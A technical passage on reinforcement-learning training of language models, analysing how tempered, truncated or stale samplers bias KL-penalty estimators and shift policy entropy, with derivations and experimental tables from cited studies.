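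These comparisons used temperature one, and the only substantial mismatch came from stale samples. In the most relevant runs, Shah and colleagues let the sampler lag well behind the learner and set β to 0.005. Using the log-ratio in the reward or k3 as a loss stabilised otherwise unstable training, while using k1 as a loss or k3 in the reward did not. None of the four gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-response KL in that setting. A biased penalty can therefore prevent collapse, but the runs do not show which distribution it leads to, or how tempering or truncating the sampler would affect training.

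### DeepSeek-V3.2's weighted k3

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek changed its own penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), multiplying k3 by an importance weight for each token:

(π/μ) · (π_ref/π − 1 + log-ratio)

DeepSeek's stated reason is that tokens get unbounded weight when the learner makes them much less likely than the reference does. It reports that the resulting large gradients add noise, degrade later samples and destabilise training.

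The correction works because the weight also depends on the learner. Differentiating π/μ contributes k3 times the score, and differentiating k3 contributes 1 − π_ref/π times the score. The two add up to

(π/μ) · log-ratio · ∇log π

so the exploding ratio π_ref/π cancels. If the sampler can draw every token, the average under μ is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) at that position. No baseline is needed, since the weighted samples behave as if they came from π. This corrects a tempered sampler as well as a stale one, though only for the choice of the next token: the prefixes still come from the sampler.

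The denominator of the importance weight must be the probability with which the engine drew the token. If the engine returns log-probabilities from before temperature and truncation, the weight is one at the first update, apart from rounding, and does not correct for the sampling temperature. The gradient is then the log-ratio times the score, averaged under μ. This is the same gradient as that of k2 used as a loss, which lacks a baseline.

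Under truncation, even the right denominator is not enough. On the kept set, π/μ is the constant π(S), so the weighted estimate has the expected gradient

Σ_{v in S} π(v) · log-ratio(v) · ∇log π(v)

The true gradient has the same terms plus a sum over the discarded set. The weight multiplies k2's gradient at each position by the kept mass, which shrinks it, but does not restore the missing sum. For the drifted learner in the earlier table, with β = 0.25, the true penalty would lower the fifth token's logit by 0.034 per unit of step size. The weighted estimate lowers it by 0.0004, about 90 times too little. The fourth token has fallen below its reference probability, and the true penalty would raise its logit, but the weighted estimate slightly lowers it.

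DeepSeek also reuses the sampler's kept set in the learner, so that both distributions have the same support and the importance weights are valid again. The estimate is then for the truncated learner, π_S. The paper does not specify whether the reference gets the same mask. If it does not, every log-ratio at a given position contains the same extra term, −log π_ref(S). In this per-token loss, that constant does not change the expected gradient, because the score of π_S averages to zero under π_S. If the code moved the penalty into the reward, the constants would add up over the response and penalise length.

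## Truncated sampling: the target restricted to tokens that can be drawn

A tempered sampler can still draw every token, so enough samples will show the reward for each one. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero. In the five-token example, top-p 0.9 excludes the rewarded token, so a longer run will not sample it unless the kept set S changes. The distribution that training moves towards then depends on S, on whether the trainer renormalises the learner's probabilities over S, and on how S changes with the learner.

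### The best policy on a fixed kept set

Suppose S is fixed and a policy p puts all its probability on S. The objective is β · log Z − β · KL(p‖π_Gibbs) for any policy, so the best p is the distribution on S with the smallest divergence from the Gibbs target. Let π_Gibbs(S) be the target's total probability for the kept tokens, and π_Gibbs,S the target rescaled to sum to one over them. Then

KL(p‖π_Gibbs) = KL(p‖π_Gibbs,S) − log π_Gibbs(S)

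Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p = π_Gibbs,S. The best truncated policy is therefore the Gibbs target conditioned on S. Its value falls short of the full optimum by

−β · log π_Gibbs(S)

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same identity to find the model that satisfies a hard constraint with the least distortion, and notes that conditioning preserves the probability ratio of any two permitted outputs. Two kept tokens with equal rewards therefore have the same probability ratio as under the reference. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives the samplers similarly, treating top-k and top-p as constraints on which tokens may have nonzero probability. The solution is the softmax renormalised over the kept tokens.

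In the five-token example, top-p 0.9 keeps the first three tokens, which have a total probability of 0.302 under the Gibbs target. Truncation therefore lowers the best achievable J by 0.25 × 1.197 ≈ 0.30, from 0.286 to about −0.013. The kept tokens all have zero reward, so the best truncated policy is the reference rescaled over S. It does worse than the unmodified reference, whose J is 0.04, because it loses a 4% chance of the reward and incurs a small divergence penalty.

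The loss from truncation equals the difference between β · log Σ_v π_ref(v) · exp(r(v)/β) taken over all tokens and the same expression taken over S. As β approaches zero, each expression approaches the highest reward available in its set. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, the loss is only about 0.005 if truncation removes 99% of the reference's probability of a correct answer, but nearly the full reward of 1 if it removes every correct answer. At the weak penalties common in training on checkable answers, it therefore matters much more whether any correct response survives truncation than how many do.

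Without a KL penalty, nothing determines how probability is divided among the correct responses that survive truncation. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in untruncated training, the penalty selects the reference conditioned on validity, but only in the limit of small β. This is the valid policy closest to the reference. Truncation adds the condition that the sampler can draw the response.

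### A cost on uncertain prefixes

The sampler can draw a longer response only if each token is in the kept set for the text before it. If the kept sets are fixed, the argument above applies to the set of drawable responses, and the best truncated policy is the Gibbs target conditioned on that set. As with temperature, adjusting each position separately gives a different result from adjusting the distribution over whole responses. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes that rescaling token by token can change which whole strings are more likely.

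The two-token model from the discussion of tied temperatures shows the difference. Its second token is `a` with probability 0.9 if the first is `a`, and 0.5 if the first is `b`. Suppose the sampler keeps both tokens at the first position but only `a` at the second. Suppose also that no response earns a reward, so the Gibbs target is the reference.

| Response | Reference | Rescaled at each position | Conditioned on drawable responses |
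|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

If a trainer renormalises the learner but leaves the reference unrestricted, every log-ratio includes the term −log π_ref(S), which is 0.11 after a and 0.69 after b. At the second position, this term is the same for every token the learner could choose, so it doesn't affect that choice. At the first position, it penalises b more than a, and the optimal odds of a over b rise from 1.5 to 2.7. Changing β doesn't affect these odds because the objective has no reward to weigh against the penalty.

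*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same quantity for models that must follow a grammar, and calls its sum over a response the cumulative "projection tax". The tax is small where the model already gives most of its probability to permitted tokens. In training, it accumulates in passages where the reference spreads its probability over many continuations. Suppose two ways of answering earn equal rewards and take 200 tokens each, but truncation keeps 95% of the reference's probability at every position in the first and all of it in the second. Compared with a reference renormalised over the same kept sets, the unrestricted reference lowers the optimal odds of the first, more open-ended way by a factor of about 28,500. An extra reward of about 0.01 would offset this at β = 0.001, but about 0.5 would be needed at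 β = 0.05.

### An untruncated learner has many end points

Now suppose only the engine truncates. The sampler never draws a discarded token, so the expected update to that token's logit is just −π(v) · E_μ[A], where A = R − b. If b is the sampler's mean of R and responses are single tokens, this is zero, so discarded logits do not move. For kept tokens, stationarity requires R(v) = b, or

π(v) = C · π_ref(v) · exp(r(v)/β) for v in S

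The constant C can take a range of values, so the condition fixes the relative probabilities of the kept tokens but not their total. It also does not determine how the discarded tokens share the remaining probability. Training therefore has a continuum of possible end points rather than a single target. All three learners below are stationary under top-p 0.9, with the same reward and β.

| Token | Reference | Same kept set, different tail | Different kept set | Gibbs target |
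|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| Second | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Third | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Fourth (reward 1) | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.695 |
| Fifth | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Tokens kept | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |

A run that starts at the reference has zero advantage in every group, so it stays there. More generally, while S is fixed, exact expected steps don't change the discarded logits or the sum of the kept logits, so the starting point determines where the run ends.

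With longer responses, the average advantage also varies between prefixes. A baseline that makes the average zero over all responses does not make it zero over the responses that begin with a given prefix. If those responses have an average advantage of −0.5, for example, a discarded token with probability 0.01 gains 0.005 in its logit per unit of step size. This is mismatch drift, because the logit rises without any evidence about the token. The drift stops if every response that can be drawn reaches the same penalised reward, but by then it may have changed the tail considerably.

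When responses are longer than one token, the relative probabilities of drawable responses can also differ between the learner and its sampler. Stationarity fixes the ratios of π(y) between these responses, but the engine divides each token's probability by the kept mass at that position. In the two-token model without rewards, an untruncated learner stays at the reference, so the sampler draws token *a* first with probability 0.60. With a renormalised learner and an unrestricted reference, this probability moves to 0.73.

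In real networks, tail probabilities change even where the formula gives no update, because prefixes share parameters. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in games in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Their agents learned that an action such as descending stairs was useless in most places, and the shared parameters also lowered its probability at the staircase before the agent had reached it. They prove that this suppression is exponential in the accumulated updates when the network represents the two situations similarly, and they measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between such representations. A language model's last layer also shares each token's weights across prefixes. A token that does badly where the sampler draws it can therefore lose probability where truncation excludes it, even where it would have been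 the right choice.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared truncated and untruncated learners in a small strategy game. The agent sampled only units that a mask marked as selectable. When the learner used the same mask, the logits of masked actions received no gradient, and the update was a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. When the learner ignored the mask, the agent still learned, but its policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, it then needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the learner used the mask.

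They also removed the mask after training with matching masks. The average return fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. This corresponds to training a language model with truncation and deploying it without. A language model should be less vulnerable, since pretraining has given it sensible probabilities for unlikely tokens, whereas the game agent started with no such prior training. But a renormalised learner also gets no direct signal about the discarded tokens.

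A penalty computed over the whole vocabulary does constrain the tail. Suppose the reward gradient uses truncated samples with their mean reward r̄ as baseline, and the code differentiates KL(π‖π_ref) exactly at each position. For a fixed S and a single-token response, the stationary learner satisfies

π(v) ∝ π_ref(v) · exp((r(v) − r̄)/(β · π(S))) for v in S, and π(v) ∝ π_ref(v) otherwise

with the same constant of proportionality in both cases. Discarded tokens keep their reference proportions, as if each had earned the average reward. The penalty still cannot reveal that the fourth token earns 1, but it rules out the stationary learner in which the fifth token has grown to 0.075.

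*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. The student's training text was sampled with top-p 0.99 to keep improbable tokens from derailing sequences, but the loss compared the two models over the full vocabulary at every position in that text. The developers masked neither model, because masking would have changed the distribution they wanted to match. Truncating the teacher to its own kept set could also have made the divergence infinite.

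### The kept set moves with the learner

So far S has been fixed, but the engine recomputes it from the current learner for every token. Under top-k, a token enters S only by overtaking the one ranked k-th, and another leaves at the same time. Under top-p, a token can also enter when the tokens ranked above it lose probability, or leave when they gain probability. Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to adapt in this way to flat and peaked distributions at generation time. During training, the kept set therefore shrinks as learning succeeds.

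If the second token earned the reward instead of the fourth, the Gibbs target would give it a probability of 0.948. Under top-p 0.9, training from the reference stops when that token's probability reaches about 0.90, because top-p then keeps only that token and every sample at the position is identical, leaving no contrast between tokens to learn from. A service using the trained model would produce the token about 90% of the time without truncation, and always with top-p 0.9.

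Top-k with k = 3 would keep two alternatives in S. In the same example, the third token's probability eventually falls below the fourth's, and the fourth token replaces the third in S. Training then lowers the fourth token's probability as well, which it had not done before, until the third token overtakes it again.

The comparison between top-p and top-k reverses when the learner's distribution flattens. Top-p never discards more than 1 − p of the probability, so if the kept tokens lose too much, others enter the kept set and the sampler begins to draw them. Wang and colleagues show that this also limits the drift. For a constant advantage c and step size η, the absolute values of the expected logit changes due to drift at one position sum to at most 2η|c|(1 − p). Top-k has no such limit. Thousands of tail tokens can together hold most of the probability, but the sampler draws none of them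 while each remains less likely than the k-th token.

Because S depends on the learner, the final learner can depend on the course of training. In the five-token example, a run at top-p 0.9 from the reference leaves the rewarded token at 4%. A second run starts at top-p 0.97, which keeps the rewarded fourth token as well as the first three. Training raises the rewarded token to 0.691, and the table's "different kept set" column shows the resulting learner. The fifth token, which the sampler never drew, ends at almost three times its probability under the Gibbs target. If the developer then lowers top-p to 0.9, the sampler keeps the fourth, first and second tokens. Their proportions are already right, so the learner does not change. Both runs finish with the same reward, β and top-p setting, but the loss from truncation, −β · log π_Gibbs(S), is about 0.30 for the first run's kept set and 0.009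 for the second's.

The gradient does not account for such changes in S. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that top-p makes the policy a discontinuous function of its parameters wherever a kept set changes, so the usual gradient formulas hold only if every kept set is treated as fixed. Suppose the first three tokens of the example lose probability proportionally until their total drops just below 0.9. The sampler's expected reward then jumps from 0 to about 0.08, but its gradient is zero just before the jump. An update can therefore cross the boundary only by accident, through drift or shared parameters.

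Rounding can also move a token into or out of the kept set. When the multi-agent system in that paper recomputed its kept sets in a separate pass, the set changed for 0.4% to 2.5% of tokens, depending on the agent. Wang and colleagues found that about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the set the trainer recomputed.

In *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kept set should widen during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems at temperature one, with an untruncated learner, importance weights on tokens and a KL penalty of 0.001. One schedule used top-k 10 for the first 50 million generated tokens, top-k 20 for the next 50 million, and the full vocabulary after that. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three runs, of the estimated percentage of validation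 problems solved after 150 million tokens.

| Training sampler | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 18.3 ± 2.5 |
| Top-k 10 | 21.5 ± 2.6 |
| Top-k 20 | 23.4 ± 1.3 |
| Top-k 10, then 20, then full | 23.3 ± 2.5 |

The schedule beat a continuation at top-k 10 from the same checkpoint in all three runs, by 1.8 points on average. This is weak evidence that a narrow set withholds tokens that become useful later. A constant top-k 20 did equally well, and the schedule and top-k 10 did not differ in a single comparison on test problems. The figures at 150 million tokens are also interpolated between widely spaced evaluations. Truncation did no visible harm here, and little was expected at β = 0.001 when some correct programs can still be drawn. But every evaluation used top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 sampling, so the results provide little information about the tail.

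### Designs that train the truncated policy

Some methods make truncation part of the policy they train. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) introduced an early one, NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. It extends PPO, a policy-gradient method with clipping. They suspected that the large vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2) was a core cause of unstable training, and borrowed invalid-action masking from work on games.

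NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and refreshes it periodically. At each position, the copy's top-p set serves as a mask, and the current policy samples only from tokens in it. The reward includes a KL penalty towards the initial model. Between refreshes, the mask for each prefix is fixed, so a learner that renormalised its probabilities over the mask would have a well-defined target, the Gibbs target conditioned on the responses that can be drawn. That target can change at each refresh. However, the published pseudocode computes PPO's probability ratio without the mask. Read literally, it combines a truncated sampler with an untruncated learner, and that combination has no single target even between refreshes.

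Ramamurthy and colleagues report that NLPO was more stable than PPO and scored better in automatic and human evaluations. A 220-million-parameter model trained with supervised learning and then NLPO outperformed a supervised model with 3 billion parameters. These results are evidence that masking helped in practice on the tasks then in use, such as continuing film reviews and summarising news, but they do not show which distribution the policy approached during training.

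*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) truncates far more lightly, and for a numerical reason. The engine and the trainer compute slightly different logits from the same weights. If no logit differs by more than a small ε, the two log-probabilities of a token differ by at most about 2ε · (1 − π(v)). This bound is close to zero for a nearly certain token and grows as the token becomes rarer. The errors on rare tokens also tend to have the same sign, because the engine is more likely to draw a token whose probability it has overestimated, so they add up over a long response.

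Their method applies min-p in both programs, with a threshold of e^(−13), or about 2.3 millionths of the top token's probability. Both programs then renormalise over the tokens they keep, and the trainer treats the kept set as fixed when it computes the gradient. The objective is the truncated policy's expected reward, without a KL penalty towards a reference. Li, Xu and colleagues bound how far this objective, J_S, can lie from the expected reward J_full of the untruncated policy with the same parameters:

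|J_S − J_full| ≤ R_max · L · (1 − m)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, L the response length, and m the smallest kept mass at any position.

For long responses, the bound is small only if truncation discards very little probability. With their limit of 16,384 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, guaranteeing a difference below 0.01 requires discarding less than 0.6 millionths of the probability at every position. The min-p threshold does not ensure this, because it limits the probability of each discarded token, not their total. In a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, that total could in principle reach about a quarter. Li, Xu and colleagues say that the kept mass is effectively one in nearly all contexts, which is plausible for such a low threshold. Their proof also gives a more useful bound, based on the expected discarded mass summed over the response instead of the mass discarded at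 the worst position. If the expected discarded mass averages one millionth per token, the difference is at most 0.016. The ordinary top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 setting discarded about 1% per token in Wang and colleagues' runs, which gives a bound of 164 at the same length, too large to be informative when the maximum reward is 1.

The experiments used Qwen3-14B-Base and mathematics problems. Without a correction for the difference between the engine and the trainer, training collapsed early. Capping the importance weights did not remove the mismatch, while pruning kept the divergence between the two stable. Combining pruning with masking samples according to their importance weights gave the best result, 26.55% above the uncorrected run's peak on a set of competition problems from 2025. Since the uncorrected run collapsed, the gain reflects stability and does not show that the pruned objective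 has a better optimum. Pruning removes so little probability that the optima of the pruned and full objectives may well be close, provided that the correct responses do not depend on the discarded tokens.

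## How the mismatch moves entropy during training

Most runs stop well before they reach a stationary policy, so the mismatch's effect during training also matters. Developers often track the policy's entropy during a run. When entropy falls too far, the responses in a group become nearly identical, leaving few differences to learn from. The text becomes nonsense if entropy rises too far.

Wang and colleagues found that sampler mismatch can raise or lower entropy. They trained all their models without a KL penalty, so their results describe the mismatch when nothing keeps the learner near a reference policy.

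### Drift and signal

At a single position, the expected update splits into two terms, with A for the advantage:

E_μ[A · ∇log π] = E_μ[A] · E_μ[∇log π] + Cov_μ(A, ∇log π)

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call the first term drift and the second signal. The signal depends on which token led to which reward. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average and vanishes when μ = π.

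The identity E_μ[∇log π] = −∇KL(μ‖π), which explains why k1 fails as a loss, also gives the direction of the drift. A constant advantage c adds −c · ∇KL(μ‖π) to the policy gradient, which moves the learner towards the sampler if c is positive and away from it if c is negative.

A pull towards a fixed sampler would be harmless because the learner would end up matching it. In ordinary training the sampler is a distorted copy of the learner, so it changes whenever the learner does and the gap between them never closes. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding a little noise to the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic game. When they never refreshed the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler was updated with the learner, those rewards gave the least stable training, and rewards centred on the group mean gave the most stable.

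### Why a group baseline leaves drift behind

Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages sum to zero over responses but not over tokens, where drift acts. If the loss weights all tokens equally, the average that matters is the net advantage N, which for a group with mean length L̄ is

N = Cov(r, L)/L̄

Here r is the reward and L the length of a response. Long responses fail more often, so the covariance is usually negative.

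How a trainer treats responses that hit the length limit can reverse the sign of N. Some trainers count them as failures. Others mask them, so they enter the group mean with a reward of zero but contribute nothing to the loss. Suppose a group has three correct responses of 600 tokens, two wrong ones of 900, and three that were cut off at 2,048. The mean reward is 0.375. If the trainer counts the cut-off responses as failures, N is −0.19. If it masks them, N is +0.125, because the cut-off responses lower the baseline but contribute no negative advantages. If it also leaves them out of the baseline, N is −0.10.

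Even with N at zero, drift remains at individual prefixes. As Marek and Ryabinin point out, the expected advantage is positive after a prefix heading for a correct answer and negative after one that already contains a mistake. The learner therefore moves towards the sampler after good prefixes and away from it after bad ones, whether or not the next token affects the reward. These movements need not cancel, because the sampler may differ more from the learner at one kind of prefix than at the other.

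### The sign law

To find what drift does to entropy, Wang and colleagues start with the effect of a single logit. Raising the logit of token v changes the entropy H at the rate −u(v), where

u(v) = π(v) · (log π(v) + H)

This is positive for tokens with probability above e^(−H) and negative for those below it. With step size η, a constant advantage moves the logits by η · c · (μ − π), so to first order the expected change in entropy is

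ΔH = −η · c · g(μ), where g(μ) = E_μ[u] − E_π[u]

The quantity g(μ) is called the sharpness gap. A sampler μ is sharper than the learner π if μ(v)/π(v) never falls as π(v) rises, and flatter if the ratio never rises. By the sign law, the gap is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, if the sampler differs from the learner and the learner is not uniform.

Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below one, with or without truncation, all give sharper samplers. With these, a positive net advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Temperatures above one without truncation give flatter samplers and reverse both effects. A temperature above one followed by truncation favours less likely tokens down to a cutoff and removes those below it. This sampler is neither sharper nor flatter than a temperature-one learner, so the sign of the effect depends on the learner's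 distribution. In the five-token example, the gap is 0.051 at T = 0.7, 0.012 with top-p 0.9 and −0.024 at T = 1.2.

The law needs a proof because u does not rise steadily with probability. In the example, its values from the first token to the fifth are 0.33, −0.08, −0.12, −0.09 and −0.04. The rarest token is close to zero because it contributes so little to the entropy. The proof starts with truncation to a set S of the most likely tokens:

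1. The gap equals the discarded mass times the difference between the average of u over the kept tokens and its average over the discarded ones, each weighted by π. It is enough to show that the kept average is higher.
2. Suppose every kept token has a probability of at least e^(−H). In that range u rises with probability, and below it u is negative, so no discarded token has a higher u than a kept one.
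3. Otherwise S contains every token for which u is zero or positive, and all the discarded tokens have negative values. The average of u over the whole vocabulary is the covariance of π(v) and log π(v), which cannot be negative because the two rise together. The kept average must then be positive.
4. Any sharper sampler is a weighted mixture of such truncations, and the gap of a mixture is the weighted average of the gaps. A flatter sampler is a mixture of distributions that keep only the least likely tokens, for which the sign is reversed.

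Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported earlier evidence for the same pattern in *SCOPE-RL*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on batches of 4,096 responses and added 64 responses sampled at a different temperature to each update. Correct responses sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while incorrect ones lowered it faster than ordinary training did. At a low temperature, the effects reversed. Changing the temperature for the whole batch, with correct and incorrect responses together, hardly altered the decline in entropy. The added responses carried signal as well as drift, so the experiment is consistent with the law but does not isolate its effect.

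### Three sources of entropy change in a batch

Wang and colleagues divide the first-order change in entropy over a whole batch into three parts. The first is each group's net advantage times its average sharpness gap. The second is the covariance between advantages and gaps within a group, which remains when the net advantage is zero. These two parts make up the mismatch drift. The third reflects whether training rewards likely or unlikely tokens, and is present even with exact sampling (temperature one, no truncation).

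The baseline affects only the net-advantage part of the mismatch drift. That part accounted for 66% to 78% of the drift in batches from a 9-billion-parameter model when over-length responses counted as failures. The covariance pushed entropy up under every rule examined, because failed responses pass through prefixes where the model is less certain and truncation removes more probability. The average gap was 0.0055 per token in completed incorrect responses and 0.0040 in correct ones.

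### A push accelerates and a pull fades

Drift changes the learner, which changes the gap, which changes the drift. Wang and colleagues solve this feedback exactly for a simplified vocabulary of V tokens, in which k tokens share one high logit and the rest share a lower one. Top-k keeps the k likely tokens. If x is the probability it discards, a constant advantage c changes x at the rate

dx/dt = −η · c · (1/k + 1/(V − k)) · x² · (1 − x)

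When c is negative, x grows at an increasing rate until two thirds of the probability lies outside the kept set. A positive c makes x shrink ever more slowly, roughly as 1/t. For example, with a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, k = 20 and 3% of the probability discarded at the start, a negative c takes as long to double x to 6% as it then takes to raise it to 50%. In the total time x takes to reach 50%, a positive c of the same magnitude would only lower it from 3% to about 1.5%.

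This asymmetry makes a net advantage of zero unsafe over long runs. Training pushes the learner away from the sampler after bad prefixes and pulls it towards the sampler after good ones. Even if the pull is stronger at first, it fades while the push accelerates, so total entropy can fall and later rise. Adding a constant to all the advantages delays the rise, but does not prevent it if the constant is smaller than the push.

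Ordinary learning usually sharpens the distribution at the same time. In the simplified model, this creates a threshold for x. The push keeps growing if x starts above the threshold, but learning reverses it if x starts below. Two runs with the same settings could then end very differently because one began with slightly higher entropy.

### Fifteen-step runs on a 2-billion-parameter model

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-2B and 7,496 mathematics problems, with 750 held out. Each training step sampled eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens for each of 16 problems, then made one update. The truncated sampler used top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95 at temperature one. Before every update, Wang and colleagues measured the learner's entropy on a fixed set of responses to 64 held-out problems, so that changes in entropy reflected changes in the policy rather than in the responses it sampled.

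About 30% of responses hit the length limit, so how they were handled mattered a great deal. The table shows the change in entropy averaged over three seeds, in thousandths of a nat per step.

| Over-length responses | Net advantage | Truncated sampler | Exact sampling | Truncated sampler, renormalised learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | +0.30 | −9.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Failed, with N set to zero | 0 | +2.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
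| Failed | −0.08 | +11.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Under truncation, masking lowered entropy and failing raised it, as the sign law predicts. This difference disappeared with exact sampling, and also when the sampler still truncated but the trainer renormalised the learner over the kept set, so the cause is the mismatch rather than truncation itself.

Wang and colleagues did 21 further runs that changed only the baseline. They kept over-length responses as failures and added a constant to the advantages in each group, so that N ranged from −0.157 to +0.066. Under truncated sampling, the change in entropy per step was linear in N, decreasing by 0.107 nats for each unit of N. Under exact sampling, the corresponding figure was +0.0011 with a standard error of 0.0027, which is indistinguishable from zero. The line for truncated sampling crosses zero at N = +0.025 because some positive net advantage is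 needed to offset the covariance between advantages and gaps.

This line would predict −29 for masking, but the measured value is −9.4. Masking removes the over-length responses, whose gaps are 1.5 times as large as those of completed ones, so the same net advantage produces less drift. The optimiser, AdamW, also responds less than proportionally to large drifts. Across 35 runs with 13 rules, the mismatch drift calculated from the logged gaps correlated at 0.97 with the change in entropy, so it is a better predictor than N alone.

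Changing the sampler while keeping the learner at temperature one without truncation gave the clearest test of the sign law. The figures are again in thousandths of a nat per step.

| Sampler | Masked | Failed, N set to zero | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | −13.5 | +4.3 | +20.3 |
| T = 1.2 | +21.5 | −6.6 | −11.6 |

All three effects changed sign at the higher temperature. Light truncation also did harm. With top-p 0.99 alone, the difference between masking and failing was 28% as large as with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95.

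Under truncation, exact token-level importance weights left 98% of that difference, because they only multiply the update by the kept probability mass, here about 0.99. Renormalising the learner's distribution left −4%, which is within the noise. At T = 0.7, dividing the learner's logits by the same temperature left 2%.

The sevenfold amplification from four clipped updates per batch came mainly from failing. With four updates, failing raised entropy by 0.124 and 0.140 nats per step in two seeds, compared with 0.012 with a single update. Clipping alone does not explain this, since the same procedure had almost no effect under exact sampling.

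### Hundred-step runs

Fifteen steps are too few to show the feedback, so Wang and colleagues extended several of these runs to 100 steps. Entropy started at 0.30 nats and held-out accuracy at about 45%. Accuracies in the table are averages over two or three seeds, except where two values appear. Over-length responses counted as failures in all runs except the masked ones.

| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy, step 50 | Accuracy, step 100 |
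|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, uncorrected | 4.4 to 5.5 at step 50 | 0% | Stopped at step 50 |
| Truncated, N set to zero | 4.5 to 6.5 | 23% | 22% |
| Truncated, N set to +0.05 | 0.40 and 0.87 | 67% | 64% and 33% |
| Truncated, drift cancelled in each group | 0.20 to 0.29 | 67% | 69% |
| Truncated, masked | 0.07 | 65% | 65% |
| Truncated, renormalised learner | 0.21 and 0.26 | 62% | 69% |
| Top-p 0.95 without top-k, N set to zero | 0.72 and 1.08 | 63% | 64% and 57% |
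| Exact sampling, N set to zero | 0.22 and 0.26 | 66% | 70% |

Entropy in the uncorrected run passed 0.5 nats at step 17. Setting the net advantage to zero delayed this by only 17 or 18 steps, and entropy then exploded as before. With N at +0.05, entropy fell to about 0.2 by steps 40 to 45 and then rose, as the feedback model predicts when the compensation is too small. Masking lowered entropy instead, and the decline slowed as the gap shrank.

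In the fourth row, the baseline was a mean of the group's rewards, weighted towards responses with larger gaps. These weights make the net-advantage and covariance parts cancel at every step, and entropy stayed bounded for all 100 steps. A fixed net advantage of about +0.05 at the start was too low, but a fixed shift of +0.13 also kept entropy bounded. The runs therefore show only that the compensation has to be large enough, not that it has to grow over time.

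With top-p 0.95 alone, entropy peaked at 1.4 and 1.7 nats and then fell. Top-p's limit on drift does not by itself explain the fall.

To test whether high entropy could keep growing without any mismatch, Wang and colleagues divided the initial model's logits by 1.2, which raised its entropy to 0.40 nats, and trained for 50 steps with N set to zero. Under truncation, where the sampler and learner differ, entropy passed 1.0 nats at steps 25 and 28, compared with steps 43 to 46 from the normal start. Under exact sampling, where they match, it returned to about 0.30 nats.

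They also cite 300-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by contributors to TRL, with one run per setting. Entropy over the last 20 steps averaged 3.63 nats with top-p 0.95 and top-k 512, 0.69 without top-p truncation, and 0.54 with a renormalised learner. The run that reached 3.63 already used importance weights against the truncated distribution.

### Accuracy at 9 billion parameters, and a second model family

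In the larger experiment, Wang and colleagues took MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B after 20 steps of uncorrected training, when it solved 78.7% of held-out problems, and trained it for ten more steps under different settings. Responses that exceeded the length limit counted as failures, and long responses that finished within it lost some reward. The results are means over four seeds.

| Sampler | Correction | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy (nats) |
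|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | None | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated | N set to zero | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Truncated | Renormalised learner | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Exact | None | 84.0% | +0.007 |
| Exact | N set to zero | 84.2% | +0.009 |

Both corrections brought truncated training to the level of exact sampling. Setting the net advantage N to zero produced a gain of 8.2 points, with an improvement in every seed, but made almost no difference under exact sampling. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 36.9% to 48.8%. But the starting model had already gone through 20 steps of uncorrected drift, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage rather than faster learning. Zero net advantage also worked here over only ten steps, and it failed over a hundred steps in the smaller model.

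The difference between masking and failing had the same sign in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct as in the 2-billion-parameter model, but was only about an eighth as large. It was −2.7 and −2.9 thousandths of a nat per step in two seeds, compared with −21.3 in the smaller model. The two models had similar average gaps and calculated drifts, so something about the model itself determines how far a given drift moves entropy. The sign law predicts the direction of the entropy change for a new model, but a developer would have to measure its size.

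### What a KL penalty would change

None of these runs had a reference model, so the effect of a penalty has to be inferred. If the reward includes the log-ratio and the baseline is the sampler's mean of the penalised reward R, the result of Cao and colleagues implies that every advantage is zero at the Gibbs target, so the mismatch causes no drift there.

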